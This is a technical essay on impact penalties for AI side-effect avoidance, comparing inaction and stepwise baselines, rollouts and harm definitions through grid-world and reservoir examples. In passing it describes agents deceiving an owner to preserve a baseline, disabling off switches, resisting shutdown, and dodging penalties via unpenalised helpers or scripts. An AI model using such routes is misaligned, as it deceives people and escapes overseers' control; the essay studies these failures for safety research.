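The incentive can extend to deceiving people. In a scenario from *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a system paints a car pink. The owner would normally notice and post about it online, which would change many computers and people's thoughts in ways that are hard to reverse. A system trying to preserve the world that would have existed without it has a reason to trick the owner into not noticing the new colour.

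But this argument covers only the consequences of completing the task. A system also changes things along the way, and people often want it to undo those changes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. Closing the door is offsetting, and it is the right thing to do. They conclude that offsetting is desirable when it reverses something that was only a means to the task, but undesirable when it reverses a result of the task. Adam Gleave suggested a more serious case, which is also one of the test cases. A system has nearly finished a nuclear power plant that will soon start up and emit radiation unless the system adds the safety features. Without the system there would have been no plant and no radiation, so the inaction baseline rewards adding the safety features.

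Naiff and Goel think that short-term offsetting is often good and rarely very harmful, but that reversing a change made long ago can do severe damage, because other people may have made decisions that rely on it. If farmers relied on the 10 cm of water when they planted their crops, pumping it back in midsummer is much worse than pumping it back the next morning.

The penalty formula doesn't distinguish closing the door from putting the vase back on the belt, because both bring the world closer to the baseline. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed accepting the incentive to offset and using the task reward to counter the bad cases. The agent would earn points for every step the vase is safe, and would lose them by putting it back.

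Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to preventing offsetting by rewarding the system after it completes its task. First, the states that follow completion can have side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the system ignore those side effects. Second, some tasks, including most reservoir management, have no distinct moment of completion. Third, a system that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being turned off. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem and call for a new baseline.

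Armstrong and Levinstein provide another possible remedy, although they designed it to let a low-impact AI be useful. They compare only worlds in which the task succeeded. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The method then compares worlds where the AI chose the winning stock with worlds where the device happened to choose it. Both include getting rich, so the AI has no reason to undo it. For the reservoir, the baseline would be a world in which 10 cm of water went downstream without the controller, perhaps because an operator opened a gate by hand. The designer would need a model that includes such an operator.

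### Inconsistency over time

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) looks for the cause of this behaviour, which he had earlier demonstrated with a robot in a grid world. The robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its attainable utility penalty uses one other goal, reaching a red button that is 7 steps away at the start. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 steps of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps and always stays at least 7 steps from the red button.

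The inaction baseline compares the robot with one that stays where it started, 7 steps from the red button. If reaching the button is worth 1 point and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the deviation at a distance of $k$ steps is $|\gamma^7 - \gamma^k|$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.25 at the closest point of the direct route, 3 squares away. If the robot blocks its own ability to move south for a few turns, so that it would need 7 turns to reach the button even from there, the deviation at that point falls to zero. The robot would accept a small loss of reward to do this, although reaching the red button was never its goal. The block lowers the deviation because the measure depends on what the robot *could* do, and the block changes only that.

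Armstrong argues that the fault lies with the search for the best policy inside the deviation measure, rather than with the baseline. The inaction baseline does not depend on anything the agent has done, so a penalty that compares the current state with it works like an ordinary reward function, unless the measure depends on which actions the agent has available, as attainable utility does. The absolute difference between two water levels involves no such search, so the reservoir controller gains nothing by jamming its own gates.

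Armstrong adds that the distinction is partly a matter of description. A blocked move can be modelled as a shorter list of actions, or as a new state in which moving south has the same effect as some other action. Under the second description the robot counts as consistent, but it still manoeuvres itself into that state. A commenter on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* asked whether it makes sense to consider an action that the formal model leaves out, such as a robot breaking its own legs. It does when the world model is incomplete, because a real controller may be able to do things its designers never listed. Armstrong's result is therefore a reason to be careful with measures based on attainable utility or reachability, but only a weak reason to reject the inaction baseline.

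### The longest simulation

The inaction baseline needs a longer simulation than the others. The model applies each null action to its own previous output, so errors can build up, and the agent can't observe the no-action world to correct them. The vase experiment used short episodes and a perfect model, so it offers little guidance on this problem.

Suppose that from day 10 onwards the operators have the controller release all the inflow, so the real level stays at 120 cm. Under the formula, the no-action level keeps rising by 3 cm a day and reaches 400 cm on day 100. If the dam is 300 cm high, water would have started to pour over it on day 67. The controller has no records of levels above 120 cm, so it has no data on how the reservoir behaves when nearly full or overflowing. The snow might also have run out by then, and people downstream would probably have had somebody open the gates.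 Armstrong and Levinstein similarly point out that if their AI failed to start, its designers would probably just try to turn it on again.

On day 100 the deviation is 280 cm if the modeled water level rises without limit, and 180 cm if it stops at the top of the dam. This 100 cm difference is ten times the controller's true impact on day 10, and it comes entirely from how the model handles an overflow that never happened.

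## The stepwise-inaction baseline

In 2019, Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline that starts the comparison afresh at every step, by leaving out only the system's latest action. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues,

$$s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)} = I(s_{t-1})$$

The stepwise-inaction baseline is the state that would result if the system acted as it did up to step $t-1$ and then took one null action. Both sides of the comparison therefore include the system's earlier actions.

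Suppose the reservoir stood at $L$ cm yesterday evening. With the controller running, today's level is $L + n - u$. Without today's release it would be $L + n$, so the deviation is

$$d = |(L + n - u) - (L + n)| = u$$

The inflow cancels, as it did with the inaction baseline, so the controller gains nothing by interfering. But the deviation no longer grows with time. It stays at 1 cm, so over ten days the real controller loses $10\beta$ points instead of $55\beta$.

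### Paying once for each action

The inaction baseline penalized the system for a change at every step until the system reversed it, so offsetting reduced the total penalty. The stepwise-inaction baseline penalizes the change only once, in the step when the system makes it. Suppose the controller has sent 10 cm of water downstream by day 10 and could pump it back on day 11. Leaving the water where it is adds no further penalty, while pumping it back adds a penalty of $10\beta$. Turner and colleagues also designed the baseline to allow for how other people respond to what the system does. If farmers plant crops that rely on the released water, those crops become part of the next day's baseline.

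The baseline is also convenient to compute because it depends only on the previous state, not on how long the system has been running. *SafeLife 1.0* notes that it suits tasks that continue indefinitely. The simulation lasts one step and can start from a level that the gauge has just measured.

The stepwise baseline works badly with a hard limit, though. If the deviation limit is 15 cm, the controller can release 10 cm a day and satisfy the limit every day, while the level falls by 7 cm a day and reaches 2 cm on day 14. With the inaction baseline, the same controller would break the limit on day 2. A penalty doesn't have this problem, because the daily penalties add up to $140\beta$ over the two weeks. A specification that combines the stepwise baseline with a hard limit needs a second limit on the running total, or it permits any amount of change in small enough steps.

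### Delayed effects

The one-step comparison misses delayed harm. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Right after the action, the vase is still whole in both the actual world and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the baseline is a world in which the agent skipped only a later action, so the vase breaks there too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise building, which is already falling when the next comparison begins.

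The reservoir has the same problem. Suppose the designer adds a variable for the height of the river at a town three days downstream. Water released on Monday reaches the town on Thursday, so the release doesn't change the river's height there on Monday. On Thursday the baseline leaves out only Thursday's release, so it still includes Monday's water. The controller could flood the town without ever registering a deviation in the river's height there.

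The usual fix is the inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The designer runs one rollout from the current state $s_t$ and another from the baseline state $s'_t$, then compares them. The vase on the belt breaks in the first rollout and stays whole in the second, and this difference appears early enough to penalise the agent for the action that caused it.

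Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single future moment, up to nine steps ahead, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead combined all future moments into a *rollout value*. Let $V(s)$ be any quantity the deviation measure uses, such as the reachability of some state from $s$. Its rollout value is a weighted average along the rollout:

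$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(I^k(s))$$

$I^k(s)$ is the state after $k$ null actions, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to 1. The deviation measure then uses $RV(s'_t) - RV(s_t)$ where it previously used $V(s'_t) - V(s_t)$. Separating out the first term of the sum gives a recursion:

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma\, RV(I(s))$$

Let $V$ be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. The vase never breaks if we start from the baseline state, so $RV(s'_t) = 1$. If we start from the current state, it stays whole for two steps and then breaks, so $RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$. The difference is $\gamma^2$, or 0.98 for $\gamma = 0.99$. If the vase broke after 100 steps instead, the difference would be $\gamma^{100}$, or about 0.37, so later harm still counts, but for less.

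Implementations should start from the sum, because the recursion that Krakovna and colleagues print, $(1-\gamma)(V(s) + \gamma RV(I(s)))$, contradicts their definition. It multiplies future values by an extra $1-\gamma$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this would shrink the penalty for the vase on the belt from 0.98 to about one millionth.

Rollouts bring back the long simulation that the stepwise baseline seemed to avoid. The later part of any comparison also then compares two simulations, even when the current state comes from a gauge. A rollout can detect delayed effects only on variables in the model. It would detect the flood in the town once the designer had added the river, but no rollout in the original model would detect harm to the wetland.

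### Grid-world results

The stepwise baseline with rollouts did well in the three grid worlds where Krakovna and colleagues ran it. In the sushi world, the agent scored close to the best possible score with every penalty. In the conveyor-belt vase world, the agent took the vase off the belt and left it off with every version of every measure, including the absolute versions that had led it to put the vase back under the inaction baseline. In the box world, the agent chose the safer route with relative reachability and attainable utility, but again pushed the box into the corner with unreachability.

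The recursive rollouts used with this baseline assume a deterministic environment, so it could not be tested in the off-switch world, which is not deterministic. None of the three worlds contained the case that turned out to matter, in which the agent has to set a delayed side effect in motion to finish its task and could then prevent it.

### Delayed effects against offsetting

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues worked through the robot that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the penalties fall as follows:

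1. The robot opens the door. The rollout from the open door contains a broken vase and the rollout from the closed door doesn't, so the robot pays for the vase now.
2. The robot is outside and the door is open. Doing nothing now leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase is in the baseline.
3. If the robot walks to the store, the vase breaks at no further cost. If it goes back and closes the door, it gets no refund.

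An absolute measure even penalizes the robot a second time for closing the door, because closing it changes what would otherwise have happened. A truncated measure ignores the harm this prevents. Under either measure, the robot has no reason to use a step to close the door.

The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, since it compares the house with one whose door never opened and the penalty lasts as long as the vase is broken. But the same mechanism made the other agent put its vase back on the belt. A system has a reason to undo an effect only if undoing it lowers the penalty. The inaction baseline provides that reason whether or not the designer wanted the effect, while the stepwise baseline doesn't provide it in either case.

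Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred the inaction baseline and relied on the task reward to protect the wanted effects. They argued that designers cannot list everything a system should avoid, but that saying which effects belong to the task is part of saying what the system should do. Lindner and colleagues' objections to this use of the task reward still apply.

A compromise is to use the inaction baseline but restart it whenever the system collects a task reward. The robot earns nothing until it reaches the store, so the baseline doesn't restart before then and the robot still has a reason to close the door. The reservoir controller collects its reward on day 10, and the baseline then restarts from that day's level, so pumping the water back would count as a new deviation. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion. If the operators reward the controller every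 day, the baseline restarts every day and becomes the stepwise baseline. The designer also has to run rollouts at each restart, or effects of earlier actions that haven't appeared yet go unpenalised.

Another idea is to drop the null action and compare each state with the one just before it. In the reservoir example, the deviation becomes $|n - u|$, which is 3 cm a day for an idle controller and zero for one that holds the level at 100 cm, so the penalty again favors interference. Being switched off would also count as a large change for a system that could otherwise have kept running.

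Some people object that a default can be terrible, and a system shouldn't get credit for letting it happen. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline describes what happens by default and was never meant to be a safe course of action. They argue that if doing nothing has bad results, the agent didn't cause them, so they are not side effects. This is a good reply for a baseline that begins before the agent has done anything, but a poor one for the stepwise baseline, because once the robot has opened the door, its own actions have partly caused the default.

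### Future tasks

The door example comes from the future-tasks paper, which derives an impact penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the system to do something else in the same environment later. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent extra reward for remaining able to complete a randomly chosen future task, where each task is to reach some goal state.

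On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere, as it did with the sushi. To remove the incentive, they run a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode for as long as the agent has been acting. This produces the state $s'$. Then they imagine two agents pursuing future task $i$, one from the real state $s$ and a reference agent from $s'$. The reward arrives only when both have reached the goal, so the task is worth

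$$V_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

where $N_i$ is the number of steps to the goal. If the person eats the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent can never reach a goal that involves the sushi. That task is then worth nothing whatever the real agent does, and saving the sushi gains it nothing.

An agent with no task reward cannot gain by interfering. The maximum of two numbers is at least as large as the second, so $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s), N_i(s'))}$ is at most $\gamma^{N_i(s')}$. An agent that follows the baseline policy has $s = s'$ and receives that upper bound, so no other policy can do better.

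In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as truncated relative reachability with the inaction baseline. In the earlier experiments, the agent using that combination disabled the off switch, and the method probably shares this weakness. The 2020 experiments did not include an off switch.

The proof also requires a deterministic world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone when this happens and avoid breaking the vase when it doesn't. Comparing the outcome with an average over all possible days would not produce this behavior, so the outcome has to be compared with the same day, with the person either coming or not. A simulator can do this by fixing its random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues found it unclear how anyone could do it outside a simulation.

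The test environments were the sushi world, the box world, a world with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles called Soko-coin, where boxes stand between the agent and two or three coins. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for the sushi world and the average number of side effects per episode for the rest.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
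|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

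Adding the baseline policy nearly eliminated interference and did not change side effects, as the theory predicts. The exact method, which computes the value of every future task, could not handle three boxes. The neural network could, but with about one side effect per episode. No row in the table uses the stepwise baseline, so the advice to prefer the inaction baseline is supported only by the door argument, not by an experiment.

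The agents in these experiments learned what the null action does by trying it, and assumed that nothing changes in any state where they hadn't tried it yet. Krakovna and colleagues report results similar to those from an exact model, but these agents had at least 50,000 episodes in which to try it. A reservoir controller that has never been idle during a snowmelt would use the same assumption to predict that the water level won't change, an error of 3 cm on the first day.

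### Learned values in place of a simulation

Attainable utility preservation, the method for which Turner and colleagues devised the stepwise baseline, can do without a simulated no-action state. It uses Q-values. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for another goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal from then on. An agent can learn these values from experience. The penalty compares the chosen action with the null action $\varnothing$:

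$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

The error moves into the value estimates. Suppose an action is harmless, and the true values of taking it and of doing nothing are both 10. If the agent has learned 10.3 for the action and 9.9 for doing nothing, it calculates an impact of 0.4 when the true impact is zero. Equal errors would cancel, but the agent will usually know least about the null action in states where it has seldom idled, so there is no reason to expect equal errors. Checking the result is also harder than with a simulation, because a verifier sees only two numbers instead of a predicted no-action trajectory.

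Q-values also handle delay badly, because they are calculated as if the agent does one null action and then acts as well as possible. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an off switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. The only other goal is to stay switched on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so they calculate a penalty of only 1 point for disabling it immediately. If the baseline were being shut down, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 points at their setting of $\gamma = 0.996$. The version that relied on learned values alone failed their off-switch test for this reason. Their remedy was to compute rollouts with a model.

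In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the model-free version to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Its board follows Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green cells, and any damage it does to them counts as a side effect.

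The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps to train a network that compresses each view of the board into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for that goal and 3.9 million steps training on the penalised reward. It was compared with an agent trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
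|---|---|---|
| Create cells, static board | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells, static board | about 75% | similar |
| Create cells, static board with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create cells, with spawners that add cells at random | 39% | 111% |

These results are good for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but they are uneven. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 27.8%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues, and a high enough penalty weight made the agent stop moving. They tested each agent on the boards it had trained on. They warn that effects far from the agent may not appear in its Q-values at all, which is how an omitted variable would look in this method.

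The penalty compares each action with the null action at that step, but the benchmark measures side effects against the inaction baseline. It compares the green cells at the end of the episode with how they would have been if the board had evolved without the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* averages each of these over 1,000 successive states, because small disturbances can greatly change how a board evolves. Even so, two runs of a board with spawners, both without the agent, differ by about 10% of the number of randomly generated cells.

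The mismatch makes the results more convincing in one respect, since the agent did well on a measure it wasn't trained on. But the grade can't detect offsetting, so an agent that wrecks a green pattern and rebuilds it before the episode ends gets a perfect score.

Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a starting-state penalty. On two of the static boards, it did less damage than the agent trained with their own method, but earned less reward. A static board stays as it started if left alone, so on those boards this penalty is close to the benchmark's own grade. With spawners on the board, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

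### Helpers

If an agent is penalized only for its own latest action, it can avoid the penalty by having something else act. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* sets out this objection. An agent builds a helper, or subagent, that pursues the task reward with no impact penalty, and from then on the agent takes only null actions. The real state and the baseline state are now identical at every step, so the penalty is zero under any deviation measure, whatever the helper does. The inaction baseline is harder to evade because it is a world in which the helper never existed. A measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of features, therefore counts everything the helper changes.

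A commenter replied that this proves little, because a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, including a helper's. With rollouts, the agent is penalized when it creates the helper, because only one of the two rollouts includes the helper's future actions. This works only if the measure registers those actions. If the only other goal is for the agent *itself* to press a button, a helper that goes elsewhere has no effect on the measure. The commenter suggested adding a goal that rewards every state except the one before the helper existed. The designer then doesn't need to define what a helper is, a problem that the other side of the discussion considered unsolved and perhaps unsolvable.

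The rejoinder was that a penalty for creating the helper isn't enough. It has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job directly. The reservoir shows how this can fail. Suppose the controller can leave a script in the dam's computer that releases 1 cm a day indefinitely. If the controller releases the water itself, each day's release lowers all later levels in the rollout by 1 cm, so it pays for 1 cm a day and for 200 cm after 200 days. If it writes the script and then idles, it pays once. The two rollouts differ by $k$ cm after $k$ days, and the weighted average is

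$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, k = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 99 cm for $\gamma = 0.99$. For any job longer than 99 days, the script is cheaper, and the saving grows without limit.

This calculation assumes that the model represents the script. The formal model of the reservoir has a variable for the water level but none for software. When a verifier checks the plan in that model, the dam releases no water in either rollout, so the penalty for writing the script is zero. Comparing the gauge reading with a simulated baseline happens to work better here. Given the right inflow, the model predicts the water level with no release, and the gauge reads 1 cm below that level every day the script runs.

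### Action-by-action checks in current agents

The stepwise comparison carries over to language-model agents more easily than the others do, because it needs only the present situation and a list of possible actions. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a primary agent scores several candidate actions at each step, always including a conservative one $a_0$ such as deferring or doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple heuristics, scores the same candidates. The penalty has the form of attainable utility preservation, with the overseers' scores $q_i$ in place of Q-values:

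$$\Delta(s, a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0)\big|$$

The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus $\lambda\Delta$. While the system runs, the method records a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 after each action and adds $\eta(\ell - \alpha)$ to the weight $\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a bad outcome ($\ell = 1$) raises $\lambda$ by 0.45 and a harmless step ($\ell = 0$) lowers it by 0.05, so $\lambda$ stays level on average when one outcome in ten is bad. This update replaces the search for a good penalty weight that the grid-world experiments needed.

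*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also compares two actions at a single step, but it measures harm to individuals. Its harm rate is the probability that the action with the better average outcome leaves someone worse off than the alternative would have. A treatment that helps most patients can still have a harm rate of 10%. Each patient receives only one of the two treatments, so nobody can observe the harm directly.

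Neither method simulates what would follow from each of the two actions, so in the overseer method the scores must account for delayed effects. If a coding agent proposes a scheduled job that will delete customer files in a week, the penalty reflects the deletion only if some overseer foresees it and scores the proposal differently from doing nothing. Once the job is in place, deferring at every later step carries no penalty, and the files still disappear. The loss affects the adjustment of $\lambda$ only after the files are deleted, when the agent may have been doing nothing for days.

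## What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines depend on what follows when the system does nothing. In a grid world, the designer can define doing nothing by adding a "stay put" action, but this is harder for a system that runs a dam or a car. Something happens at the controls whatever the software does, so the designer has to decide which of the possibilities counts as doing nothing.

### Five definitions of inaction

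Inaction can mean that nobody ever deployed the system, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's switched-off world. Even an idle system can influence its environment by being there, as Lindner and colleagues note. Suppose the reservoir had an outlet pipe that lowered the water by 0.5 cm a day, and engineers sealed it when they fitted the controller's gates. If nobody had deployed the controller, the pipe would still be open. The model therefore has to represent the dam as it was before the installation and whatever people changed to make room for the controller, including pipes, staff and contracts.

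Using the null action requires much less of the model, which only has to represent how the world responds to one fixed command. But someone has to choose that command, and the choice depends on the interface. The reservoir's null action is to release nothing. If the controller instead sent *changes* to the gate opening, the obvious null command would be "no change", which would leave a gate that was already releasing 1 cm a day still releasing it. The stepwise baseline without rollouts would then penalize the controller only for the day it opened the gate. Its ten-day penalty would fall from $10\beta$ to $\beta$ for releasing the same amount of water.

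A designer might also define inaction as switching the system off now. For a single step, Krakovna and colleagues equate this with the null action. But at a real dam, a power cut might close the gates and set off an alarm that brings an operator, so the model has to represent the hardware without power, the alarm and the operator's response. For example, the operator might take two days to arrive and then release 2 cm a day.

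Another option is a fixed safe policy, such as releasing 2.5 cm a day to keep room for floods. The model has to represent the policy, any sensors it relies on and how the world responds.

Finally, the baseline can be a world where people do the task instead. That requires a model of what they know, how quickly they act, and what other work they would have to drop. Suppose an operator working the gates by hand would release 1 cm a day, just as the controller does.

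The real level on day 10 is 120 cm. The baselines below are for a real inflow of 3 cm a day, with each kind of inaction beginning on the first day.

| Definition of inaction | Release | Baseline level on day 10 | Controller's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | 0.5 cm a day | 125 cm | 5 cm |
| Null action | none | 130 cm | 10 cm |
| Switched off | none for 2 days, then 2 cm a day | 114 cm | 6 cm |
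| Fixed safe policy | 2.5 cm a day | 105 cm | 15 cm |
| People do the task | 1 cm a day | 120 cm | 0 cm |

With a deviation budget of 8 cm, the controller passes under three definitions and fails under two, although it released the same water each time. The definition in the last row removes the incentive to offset, but it measures only the effects that automation adds. If the operator's releases would have ruined the wetland, a controller that copies them can ruin it with a measured deviation of zero.

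### The winding road

Krakovna and colleagues themselves point out a problem with the null action. Suppose an agent is driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

The rollout value shows how much of the penalty disappears. Let $V$ be 1 while the coffee is in the cup and 0 once it has spilled. On a straight, empty road where the car would roll safely to a stop, the baseline has a rollout value of 1. A spill reduces the current state's value to 0, so the deviation is 1. On the winding road, suppose the car would crash three steps after the baseline state. The baseline's rollout value is then $1-\gamma^3$, or about 0.03 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The penalty for spilling the coffee is therefore about 3% of what it would be on the straight road, and the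 penalty for destroying anything else the crash would destroy shrinks by the same proportion.

Without rollouts, the agent would receive the full penalty, because one step after the null action the car is still on the road and the coffee is still in the cup. But the measure would then not detect delayed harm.

An absolute measure also penalises good driving. Each correct turn of the wheel postpones the crash by one step, which changes the rollout value by $\gamma^3 - \gamma^4$, or about 0.01. After a hundred steps of careful driving, the agent's total penalty is roughly the same as the penalty for spilling the coffee on the straight road.

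Lindner and colleagues criticise the rollout that follows the agent's own action because it assumes that the agent never acts again. A robot that jumps in such a rollout can't prepare its landing. They suggest using a different policy in this rollout, such as the agent's current one. That would be more realistic, but it wouldn't protect the coffee, because the baseline would still end in a crash.

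The inaction baseline handles the spilled coffee correctly if the car starts out parked. The coffee would have stayed in the cup if the car had never moved, so the penalty counts the whole spill. However, Lindner and colleagues point out that a system may take over from a human driver while the car is moving. The car then crashes almost immediately in the no-action trajectory, and the penalty compares the agent's driving with a wreck for the rest of the trip.

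If a dam's reservoir is full and the null action is to release nothing, water will soon pour over the top and flood the town. A controller that floods the town by opening the gates too far then receives only a small impact penalty, because the town floods in the baseline too. This happens even if the model includes the river.

### Asleep at the wheel or still in the garage

AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna have argued about which baseline matches what people mean by someone's impact on them. Krakovna imagined a crowded bus where one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. To isolate the first passenger's impact, she would compare the ride with one where that passenger does nothing and the thief still takes the wallet. She considered this comparison, called stepwise inaction, the natural choice for measuring what one agent causes.

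Shah replied with an example from traffic. The stepwise baseline compares another driver's driving with that driver falling unconscious at the wheel. If all the other drivers fell unconscious, there would be accidents everywhere and a huge traffic jam, so under this baseline every other driver constantly has an enormous impact on you by continuing to drive. He thought it would match intuition better to compare what people do with what you *expected* them to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while a driver who passes out has a large one.

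Krakovna agreed that the stepwise form had problems and moved to the inaction baseline, where the other driver never leaves the garage. Shah objected that a person's life has no obvious point at which to begin the comparison, whereas in reinforcement learning it can begin at the start of the episode. Shah also objected that if nobody else ever leaves the garage, the roads in the baseline are always empty, so by comparison you are constantly suffering the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph.

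Krakovna objected that expectations are counterfactuals too, and that a designer would have to get them from people, whose expectations are subjective and sometimes contradictory. Shah agreed, but he was describing what people find impactful, not proposing a penalty, and he suspected that no natural baseline exists. He still thought the driving case was a reason against using stepwise inaction as the baseline for a penalty.

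One fix is a default that suits the task. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but they warn that such a policy is hard to define in a task-independent way. A designer who has to write separate safe policies for roads, dams and kitchens is supplying the human input that the penalty was meant to avoid. Lindner and colleagues add that writing such policies takes time and expert knowledge and isn't always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties can be used there.

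Guaranteed safe AI may reduce the work of specifying a baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with a backup system that maintains a smaller set of core safety rules when the car leaves the conditions its model covers. Engineers have to specify and verify that backup anyway, so they could also use it as the baseline. This would give them a safe default for one kind of vehicle, but not a general definition of inaction.

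### Default utilities and default actions

Formal definitions of harm face the same choice, because they have to say what a harmed person is worse off *than*. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition that a safety specification could use. It assigns each outcome $o$ a utility $U(o)$ between 0 and 1, and it includes a default utility $U_0$, the expected or normal level in the situation. An event $X = x$ causes harm if two conditions hold:

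1. The actual outcome $o$ is worse than the default: $U(o) < U_0$.
2. There is an alternative $x'$ such that $X = x$ rather than $X = x'$ causes $o$ rather than some better outcome $o'$.

They call this a starting point, and concede that implementing it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

The definition comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Halpern is an author of both works. They show how the default matters with the example of a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default utility includes the tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same decision only fails to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility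 as an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about.

The farmers below the dam could have the same dispute. Suppose a release of 1 cm a day gives them a utility of 0.6 and 2 cm would give 0.8. If they have always received 2 cm, the default is 0.8 and the controller harms them by releasing 1 cm. If they have no claim to more than 1 cm, the default is 0.6 and releasing 1 cm doesn't harm them. The water level is the same in both cases, so the reservoir model can't determine which default is right.

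Beckers and colleagues also account for harm that a simple comparison with inaction misses. In one of their examples, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp where rebels were about to kill everyone. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, yet it plainly harmed them. Under the full definition of causation, some facts can stay as they actually were while the action changes. The rebels actually killed no one. If that stays true and the drone drops no bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

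The same method would solve the coffee problem. We can hold fixed the fact that the car did not crash and replace the agent's swerve with the null action. The coffee then stays in the cup, so the swerve counts as the cause of the spill. This works only if the model has a variable for the crash. Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general, and Beckers and colleagues rely on the relevant models having few variables.

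Another of their examples shows that the list of available actions matters as much as the default. An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead, 8 seconds before impact. The system assumes that its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence instead. Let Bob's utility be 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car, and 1 if he escapes injury. The default utility is also 1. The manufacturer let the system choose only between doing nothing and hitting the fence. Under the full definition, hitting the fence harms Bob but does not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the model makes hitting the fence a strict harm.

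Dalrymple and colleagues use a simplified account of causation, in which it depends only on what would have happened under the alternative. In the two-option model, nothing counts as harm under that account, because the only alternative leads to the worse crash.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action* instead of a default utility. For an action $a$ with outcome $y$, the harm compared with the default action $\bar a$ is

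$$h(a, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(U(Y_{\bar a}) - U(y),\, 0)\big]$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default would have produced in the same circumstances, given what actually happened. This is a truncated difference, like the one in relative reachability.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% recovery. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. The expected harm of doing nothing depends on the default. It is zero if the default is no treatment and 0.3 if the default is treatment 1, which would have cured 60% of the half who die untreated.

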